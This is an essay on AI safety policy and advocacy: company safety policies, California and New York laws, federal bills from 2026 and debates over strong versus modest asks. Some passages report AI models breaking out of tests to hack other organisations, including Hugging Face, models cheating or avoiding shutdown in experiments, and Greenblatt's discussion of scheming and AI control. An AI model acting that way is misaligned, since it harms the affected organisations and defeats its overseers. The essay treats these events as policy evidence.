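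Karnofsky also disagreed with people who wanted an immediate pause about which approach had better prospects. He had hoped for far more political will to slow AI down than has appeared, and admits that this undermines some of the original hopes for RSPs. But he thinks it counts even more against an immediate pause. He had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs or for other rules meant to slow AI immediately, and more support for rules based on testing. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original RSP implied, because the earlier pause would have denied researchers the chance to learn from more capable models while preventing almost no extra risk.

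Habryka replied that bills with liability rules and proposals to halt data centre construction had gained real support, while he knew of no serious proposal for a law imposing consequences when a model fails a test. Karnofsky's approach did better if one counts enacted laws and what companies now do, but Habryka's looks stronger on demanding proposals that politicians have taken up. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if the people who designed tests and policies had spent those years talking to legislators.

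Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, made the more specific accusation that Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. If so, the substitute effect reached governments as well as advocates. Thomas answered that the aim had been to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked. He also thought it had helped to try them voluntarily first, because precise thresholds turned out to be very hard to set years ahead and a law full of bad ones might have caused a backlash.

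His second point has some merit, because a testbed is partly meant to show what doesn't work. But finding out took more than two years, and after the revision Hubinger wrote that RSPs were now extremely unlikely to turn into regulation and that people should expect less from them than before.

Karnofsky also treats political will as something a company has to accept. One of his readers objected that the leaders of AI companies help create it, and that Amodei had for years told the public that a pause wasn't worth considering. Critics of RSPs gave the same reply in 2023. The evidence from Anthropic can't settle much on this point, because the company never campaigned for a pause to see whether opinion would move.

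### How other companies have kept their policies

Wildeford cited Google as a warning. The company promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then formally dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and the state of the world. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a record of similar changes to AI safety policies and breaches of them. Gallagher (2026) described four cases from that record in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

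In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against a model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that its policy was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, one of them Mowshowitz, found no ambiguity in the policy, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the model came out.

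In the same month, Google released an updated reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson pointed to the older model's evaluations, and later said Google had done more. Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the release, so users may have been using a new model that week whose evaluations nobody outside Google had seen.

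xAI gave itself an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing that rule, in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%, just inside the limit. The full policy was itself six months late by the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul.

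Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it. The detailed RSP therefore remained voluntary, and the legally binding document contained few specific obligations. RSP v3.0 followed soon after and is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which the major American developers said they wouldn't develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't control.

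These four cases come from a watchdog that looks for failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies keep their word. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 found that twelve companies had published or updated safety policies in 2025, but that outside assessments of their compliance were still limited. The cases do show how the failures happen. In three of the four, the company said that its rule didn't cover the model in question or that an earlier test was good enough. xAI exceeded its limit even though it was the clearest of the four, but that clarity let outsiders see the breach at once. Campaigners for cage-free eggs also relied on clear commitments, and they could embarrass companies in front of customers, whereas AI developers have so far had less to fear from being caught.

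Gallagher concluded that independent audits won't be enough if companies write the standards they are audited against, as happened with Responsible Care. She pointed to accounting, where an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the rules for public companies. A similar system would be a strong demand on AI developers, since they would lose control over what counts as safe.

### The White House accord

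In 2026 the federal government began asking for voluntary commitments of its own. A draft order from May would have given officials 90 days to review the most powerful models. President Trump put off signing it, reportedly after industry objections, and the order he signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The companies may simply have bargained the government down, though the 90-day proposal may have made 30 days seem acceptable by contrast. In August the leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration had decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone is following it.

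Several developers then disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to set up:

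- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

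Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no new legal requirements, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves, but they didn't adopt a common testing method or accept a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) noted.

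The accord is broader than any one company's RSP because it covers the main American rivals at once. That partly addresses Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, although the accord doesn't include Chinese developers. But it requires much less than an RSP, with no capability thresholds and no promise to delay a model if the controls fail. Those were the parts of an RSP that could have cost a developer a lot of money.

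Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that officials met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

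These deadlines are a small example of a voluntary measure becoming tighter in only two months. They are also much easier to check than a promise about future models, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It is harder to tell what the auditor will measure, since the companies are still writing the standards. A company could meet every deadline with an auditor that checks very little.

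The accord could still make binding rules more likely. Its signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and companies that already pay for audits may want their competitors to pay too. But the accord could also take the place of such rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), observed that the administration chose self-policing just as calls for regulation were growing. A president who opposes new rules can now say that the companies have dealt with the problem. Amodei still asked Congress for binding rules two months after signing the accord.

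The accord's supporters will have better evidence that it is a step toward regulation if an auditor finds a serious problem and the government responds with a rule. Currently, the auditor would report to the board of the company that hired it, and only that company would have to decide what to do.

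## Strong and modest AI bills, and what became of them

While AI companies were writing their own policies, California's legislature passed two bills by state senator Scott Wiener on the same catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stronger one, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the weaker one, SB 53, exactly a year later.

### What SB 53 left out

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
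| Who it covers | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety policy | Write one before training, publish it and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Releasing a model | Illegal if the model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No such rule |
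| Shutting a model down | The developer must be able to do it | No such rule |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Introduced | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 |
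| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 |

SB 1047 was strong only by comparison, since it included neither a pause nor licensing. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib pointed out that the bill left companies to choose their own safeguards. But it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or comparable damage. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published policy, and allows any release that the policy permits.

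SB 53 also has lower fines. Under SB 1047, a violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing power could have cost its developer $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit. SB 53 does add one useful requirement, that large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Bengio, Hinton and Musk supported it. In August 2024 Wiener removed a proposed state agency from the bill and agreed that the attorney general could sue over poor precautions only after they had caused harm or an imminent danger. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but most of the other opponents remained opposed. SB 53 met much less resistance.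 Anthropic endorsed it, and the AI policy writer Anton Leicht recalls in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that SB 1047's opponents ultimately accepted it without much objection.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also singles out the largest models, so this probably wasn't his main objection. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow the report.

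SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto left California with weaker requirements that came about a year later. Advocates did win a modest law, SB 53, after the stronger bill failed, as the contrast effect would predict. But AI models had improved a great deal by the time SB 53 passed, and California might have passed it even if nobody had proposed SB 1047.

### Should SB 1047 have named the danger?

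Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He thinks SB 1047 didn't help the wider debate and may have done it a lot of harm. The bill barely alluded to human extinction. In his view, people concluded from this that anyone who talks about AI killing everyone won't be taken seriously, and that annual safety reports would more or less deal with the problem. He suspects that the bill also led Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance to see AI safety as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, and made Newsom and Pelosi more opposed to doing much.

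Soares wanted a bill that openly described a looming danger of extinction, as scientists and industry leaders had done, and was designed to prevent it, not the same bill with a few tougher clauses. He remembers saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on the conversation, though he admits this memory could be hindsight.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked whom a stricter bill would have won over. The companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047, and who probably persuaded Newsom, would have found a stricter bill easier to attack, he argued. Some of SB 1047's supporters would not have seen the stricter version as a step in the right direction. Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover but was far from sufficient.

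Shlegeris and Soares also disagree about why politicians in Washington became more willing to listen. Shlegeris attributes the change almost entirely to better AI models. Soares says that elected officials were already surprisingly receptive in late 2024, and that experiments in which models cheated or avoided being shut down persuaded people at least as much as new capabilities did. He also credits the advocates who had spent years speaking bluntly to Congress. Under either explanation, officials would become more receptive as models improved and advocates kept talking, so it's hard to tell which is right.

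The veto doesn't settle the argument either. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, and one person, the governor, rejected it. Suppose someone thinks SB 1047 had a 60% chance of being signed if Shlegeris understands politics better, and a 40% chance if Soares does. If they began undecided, the veto should leave them only 60% confident that Soares understands politics better. Even 60% is too high, because the two men mainly disagree about how SB 1047 would have compared with a bill nobody wrote. Soares could also be right about the public debate even if the bill he favored would have died in its first committee, and nobody measured how SB 1047 affected that debate.

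### Taking the law on offer

Salib was writing about a different group of critics, who agreed that catastrophic AI risks called for targeted rules but opposed SB 1047 or New York's RAISE Act, which had passed the state legislature in June 2025. They complained that terms such as "unreasonable" were vague, that state enforcers had too few resources, that the fines suited neither large companies nor small ones, and that there might not be enough auditors. Salib replied that most of these complaints apply to any law. He thought people should reject an imperfect bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect a legislature to offer it.

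The same test applies to safety advocates who hold out for something stronger. In the earlier two-round example, a modest measure that reduces risk is worth having even if there is never a second round, and Salib expected no federal law for years. But he compared an imperfect law with no law, and didn't ask whether passing it would make a better one harder to get.

The RAISE Act was weakened before it became law. The version Salib defended covered developers who spent at least $100 million on training. It required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters, with fines of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final version drops the general duty to prevent unreasonable risks and limits fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It is stricter than SB 53 in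 some ways, since developers must report incidents within 72 hours and a new state office will oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Salib correctly predicted that states would copy one another instead of writing incompatible laws, but New York copied the weaker bill. Less than three months after SB 53 became law, Hochul used it to bring RAISE down to roughly the same level, which looks like a substitute effect. Without SB 53, though, she might have vetoed RAISE altogether, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

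Later state measures are better evidence for a step effect. Illinois's SB 315 brings back annual audits, starting in 2028. In 2026, California considered two bills on outside assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405. On 9 September, Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, said it would support the new measure at about the time Newsom's office announced the signing.

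Each of these measures adds something to SB 53, but they mostly restore what SB 1047 already contained. Illinois's audits will begin two years after California's would have. None of these laws restores SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model. Other events may also explain the states' progress. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which probably gave legislators a stronger reason to act than anything in SB 53.

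### Laws built on companies' own policies

Gallagher argues that SB 53 and RAISE inherit the weaknesses of the company policies they rely on. The laws set few minimum standards for what a policy must contain, provide no independent check on whether a company follows it, and do little to stop the company from weakening it. Anthropic's separate, thinner policy for SB 53 showed how easily a company can comply with such a law. The maximum fine for a single violation is also tiny for companies this size. When Gallagher was writing, OpenAI was worth about 730,000 times that amount.

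Gallagher accepts that legislators had to build on what the industry already did if they wanted to pass anything. Dean Ball, one of the critics Salib was answering, considers SB 53's lack of detail an advantage because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to pick the best safeguards. Gallagher thinks he is probably right that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, but says it doesn't follow that the companies should. She points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which a government decides what results it wants, then licenses competing private bodies to work out how to get them.

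Illinois's audits may achieve as little as Responsible Care's did if the policies they check are weak. But if legislators later add common standards, auditors will already be at work and the companies will be used to them. A law that does very little by itself could still have this step effect.

### Steps backwards, and preemption

Legislators can also loosen laws before they take effect. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and put off similar duties for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement didn't cover the separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. But it shows that a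 distant start date gives a law's opponents time to win a delay.

In the United States, the larger threat to state laws has been preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. Another bill, H.R. 5388, introduced that September, would temporarily block certain state laws. It was still in committee that December, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). Republican leaders then failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, as Gallagher notes, the White House asked Congress to override state laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety policies or independent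 checks.

Leicht thinks safety advocates should have sought a deal with supporters of faster AI development before both groups lost their influence. He points out that voters who worry about AI mostly worry about jobs and children. As those concerns grow, he argues, groups that represent them will gain influence but have no reason to use it on catastrophic risk. If safety advocates get a clause into a child-protection bill, it will be the first thing cut when someone needs another vote.

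In his deal, advocates would accept a fairly broad ban on state AI laws in return for narrow but strong federal safety rules. A federal copy of SB 53 wouldn't be enough, since advocates could probably keep SB 53 without a deal. He thought the federal rules would need to at least include some testing before release, or apply to whole companies instead of individual models. Talks would have to start privately, because advocates would lose allies if they offered a deal in public and it fell through.

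Leicht underestimated how much attention catastrophic risk would get. He didn't expect a warning shot or a larger movement to be enough, and he thought the midterms would make an agreement harder. After the Hugging Face attack, people in the industry resigned or gave public warnings, and members of both parties began proposing safety bills. Waiting also seems to have brought advocates better offers. In 2025, supporters of preemption wanted it for ten years and offered no safety rules in return. A year later, a bipartisan House bill offered audits and emergency powers in return for three years of preemption.

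Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. The Commerce Department would license outside assessors, and the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is much stronger than anything in SB 53. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the override made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

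If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, it might block Illinois's audits until 2030, depending on how courts read it. Advocates who expect states to keep adding requirements would give up several chances to tighten the rules, but they would gain something no state has offered, a federal power to stop a dangerous project. Someone who thinks the most dangerous period will come within three years should find that trade easier to accept, provided the government would use the power.

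### The federal bills of 2026

By late 2026 members of Congress had proposed bills ranging from a simple off switch to a permanent ban:

| Proposal | Main demand | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch that companies control | One senator's objection stopped it on 16 September |
| Warner's safety bill | Mandatory review of models | One senator's objection stopped it on 29 September |
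| Bill by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Still under negotiation | Senate talks stalled in September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act | Testing by the Energy Department | Went to committee in September 2025 |
| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | A kill switch, and government power to order a shutdown | Too little support for a floor vote by September |
| Frontier Act | Audits and emergency powers, with preemption | Too little support for a floor vote by September |
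| Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause, federal approval and a permanent ban | In committee |

The modest bills did no better than the strong ones. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, chose a kill switch run by the companies themselves because he thought nothing else was possible before the midterms. He asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that a broad mandate might cover search engines or software that checks prescriptions. Paul offered a committee to study the subject, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

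Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, ran into the same problem with his AI safety bill two weeks later. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) notes that two of his other bills, on healthcare cybersecurity and the tax service's customer service, did pass the Senate. We can't infer from a single objection how many senators would have voted for either AI bill, so neither failure is strong evidence about whether the bill was too demanding. Supporters of a modest bill need either a proposal that no senator objects to or a Senate leader willing to give it floor time.

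The bill with the best chance of getting that time came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators disagreed over how far it should go. Warner complained in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of it concerned reporting incidents after they happened. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by 29 September it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

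Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord the same day, but talks on the bill were already in trouble, and a report that they had stalled came out early that morning. The accord may still have made a law seem less urgent. Senators knew by then that Trump was inviting AI executives to the White House, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had already said that companies could police themselves.

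Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been pending even longer. They introduced it on the day Newsom signed SB 53. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for every day a violation continues. SB 53 caps its fine at $1 million per violation.

### A bill that does name the danger

On 25 March 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a different strong bill, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September, he and Greg Casar proposed regulating AI development directly.

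The Casar and Sanders bill would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explained that companies would then need to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Superintelligence would stay illegal, and the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people or change their own functions. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, identifies the two versions as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and says the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, above that threshold, which is a tenth of California's.

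The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they planned to introduce, included systems that match or exceed people's abilities across a broad range of tasks. Opponents could have argued that this covered products already on sale. By the time Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, a system had to exceed human abilities across most domains, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The narrower definition still leaves a lot to interpretation, and the bill allows prison sentences of up to 20 years.

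This bill is much closer than SB 1047 to the one Soares wanted, and the early reactions give some support to both sides of his dispute with Shlegeris. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said it preferred a more measured approach. Warner, who wanted Congress to pass safety standards by the end of the year, called talk of human extinction "over the top". Shlegeris would expect a blunter bill to lose the support of legislators like him.

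None of this proves that the strong bill hurt the others. Senators were already divided before Sanders and Casar published it, and Paul objected to the kill switch over broad mandates. It's also too early to see a contrast effect. Sanders and Casar called their bill a starting point and wanted it to be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress, so a fairer test will come in 2027.

### What a new Congress could do about a veto

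Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control both chambers but can't override a Trump veto by themselves.

An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. With 56 Democrats, that means winning over four Republicans, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible for AI. Even if every Democrat votes for it, a bill that has to survive a veto can only be as strong as the eleventh most sympathetic Republican senator and roughly the fortieth most sympathetic Republican representative will accept. Advocates get no law if they ask for slightly more than those two would support, and a weaker law than they could have had if they ask for slightly less. Before the vote, nobody knows exactly how strong a bill the two will accept.

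Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, describes several ways to work around a veto. Congress can attach measures to bills that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as those that fund the government or the armed forces. In such a deal, Wiblin would first seek money for the federal centre that tests AI models. The other side can use the same method, and supporters of preemption tried it twice in 2025.

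Congress can also act without passing a law. Committees can make company staff testify under oath about what models they are training and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. Senators can hold up nominees for jobs that involve AI. Hearings are a modest measure, but they could lead to a stronger bill, because evidence of a serious problem might win over the Republicans needed to pass it. Wiblin doesn't think these workarounds would be enough, and wants California to act as a stopgap.

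Democrats could instead seek a bill Trump would sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that they might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. That could produce a law, but the framework doesn't cover catastrophic risk. Leicht had warned that Congress might regulate AI and leave out frontier safety.

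Wiblin thinks only another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. He wants people to draft strong legislation now, because in the weeks after a disaster Congress would have little time to think and many legislators would know little about AI. He expects the slogan then to be "ban superintelligence." The Sanders and Casar bill would be one of the few drafts available, and its definition of superintelligence would matter far more than it does in committee.

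## What advocates report from working inside and outside companies

Several people in the debate over strong and modest asks make such requests as part of their job, and they have described how companies and legislators respond. Most who work with AI companies report that the companies will give up very little for safety, while most who lobby legislators report that blunt warnings are received better than their colleagues predicted. These advocates have first-hand experience that few others have, but nearly all of them recommend the approach they already work on.

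### What companies will give up for safety

Ryan Greenblatt works with Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, which develops safety techniques and tries to get AI companies to use them. In 2025 he argued that companies probably wouldn't produce "high-assurance" safety cases if AI that could replace virtually everyone who does mental work came soon. Such a case would have to show that a company was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, perhaps with a total risk below 0.25% over its lifetime. If a company built such AI within four years, he put the chance of an adequate safety case below 20%.

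The company would first have to protect its model's weights against the world's best state hackers. Greenblatt thought no company could do this in that time without crippling its own work. It would also have to rule out scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. He saw only about a 15% chance of evidence good enough to bring his estimate of scheming down to 3%. Another argument would then have to justify a further reduction in risk, about twelvefold, to 0.25%. The best candidate is AI control, meaning safeguards that should work even against a scheming model, but he thought there was a 40% chance that control couldn't reduce the risk even tenfold without too great a burden.

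Companies could use earlier AI systems to speed up this research. Greenblatt thought that would add about six years' worth of work under optimistic assumptions, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases themselves.

He didn't expect any company to hold back just because it couldn't make the case. He also didn't think the more careful companies should, since a careful company that stays in the race can use its AI to reduce the danger from its rivals. He doubted that companies would pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% chance of existential catastrophe every year, though some might if their leaders put the risk above 50%. He noted that a company that meant to pause could ask its employees to hold it to the promise, and that none had done so.

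Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause promise fits this prediction. Greenblatt also has a stake in the prediction, because Redwood's work on safeguards that are easy to adopt is more valuable if companies refuse more demanding ones. But his conclusion that researchers should spend less time on tests that would only matter if companies acted on bad results, and more on finding evidence of danger that outsiders can understand, should also interest people who want much stronger measures.

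Shlegeris has explained why many safety researchers still plan for demanding measures that companies won't adopt. Company staff don't like to say how little delay their employers would tolerate, because an accurate answer makes the employer look reckless. People outside the companies avoid discussing modest measures because they fear making weak safety standards more acceptable, and because they hope that asking for a lot first will make companies more likely to agree to a smaller request.

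The experiments on that effect are not very encouraging for advocates. If nobody works out the easy measures in the meantime, advocates have nothing ready when a company says no. Shlegeris has said that about 40 such measures, none of which seems very hard, would together probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI. One reader recalled that he meant systems of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. Shlegeris has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or will to adopt.

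### Who stays better informed

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris argues that asking for measures that would place little burden on AI developers helps him think clearly. He uses "radicals" for people who push for much more burdensome restrictions on AI development, as PauseAI and Soares's institute do. As a moderate, he mostly talks to company staff who know the subject and will judge him harshly if he bluffs. Radicals mostly address legislators and the public, who know less and have less time, so radicals spend their time working out what will get attention. He can also make a specific request and see whether anyone acts on it. He thinks radicals get less of this feedback and may be more easily fooled by people who only pretend to agree with them.

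He admits that he hasn't settled his view, and that moderates could be better informed and still be wrong about strategy. He also thinks that working inside an AI company, rather than advising one from outside, poses substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates are people selected for beliefs that sound reasonable. He pointed to researchers at Open Philanthropy, whose 2021 forecast gave 2050 as the median date for human-level AI, and to a report that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Other readers corrected his description of the second example, and he accepted the correction. One of them said he was attacking moderate beliefs when Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies, and that a person can think the danger is extreme and still ask for small changes. That distinction is fair, but Yudkowsky is still partly right, because well-informed listeners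 can catch a bad argument only if they don't share the mistake.

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris later said that taking the companies' point of view was a healthy exercise, since their staff often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things. But he worries that it biased him towards thinking too much about what he could do with weak influence, and too little about how to bring about major changes. He now leans more towards pushing companies to accept bigger sacrifices. People rarely publish evidence against the way they have chosen to work, so this admission deserves more weight than another moderate's report that moderation works.

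### Saying what you fear

Nate Soares, who wants an international halt, argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that advocates who fear human extinction should say so, because this works better than raising a milder worry they think will be easier to hear. He and others who replied to the essay discussed several reasons. Listeners are often willing to hear the real concern, and a meeting spent on something else wastes a chance to raise it. People also notice when a demand doesn't match the alarm behind it. If AI might kill everyone, a bill that asks for annual reports looks odd. A politician who hears only about bioweapons this year may be exasperated to learn next year that the visitor's main fear was something else.

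He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The strongest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

The guests had clearly misjudged their host, and the story shows that advocates sometimes hide a belief from people who share it. It doesn't show that candour changes minds, because the official already held this view. Critics have told Soares that officials like this one may just be saying what they think their supporters want to hear, and he isn't free to share the details that might answer that objection.

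Soares's better evidence comes from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People with a distant personal connection to the two, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Cold emails to celebrities mostly got no answer, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Few advocates report their failures alongside their successes, so this account is unusually useful. But Soares also used the essay to ask readers to preorder the book, and a retired general risks much less by praising a book than a senator would by voting for a ban.

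Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly when the essay was written. Soares sees this as a reason to keep going. It could equally mean that candour wins sympathy more easily than support.

One of Soares's friends, who had helped write SB 1047, said the endorsements were slightly at odds with what they had thought people in Washington would accept. Soares notes in a footnote that the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, because people who respond well to bluntness in 2025 might not have done so two years earlier. Soares also reports disagreeing with some friends about Vice President Vance's answer when someone asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. Those friends thought he was set on a race, while Soares thought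 he had started to think about the right problem.

Shlegeris objected that the essay made too many claims at once. If Soares meant that advocates should always tell any politician how they see the issue, Shlegeris thought that was obviously false, though perhaps good advice for Soares and many people they both knew. Another commenter agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but warned them not to treat a belief as obvious when their listeners don't find it obvious.

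### ControlAI's meetings with legislators

ControlAI has tried Soares's advice on a large scale. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) says he originated the group's approach, the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff email legislators, explain the risk of extinction to those who agree to meet, and ask for their public support. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction or superintelligence. By February 2026, the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. Alfour says persuasion is the easiest part, because most legislators have never heard about the danger.

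ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and met staff at more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. By 5 May, 125 British lawmakers had signed, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which compares the campaign with eight others. Both of its writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. A selection of their figures:

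| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time | Total staff | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 9–15 | A statement calling for binding AI regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 | About 5.5 years | About 15, mostly volunteers | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | About a year | 4–6 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
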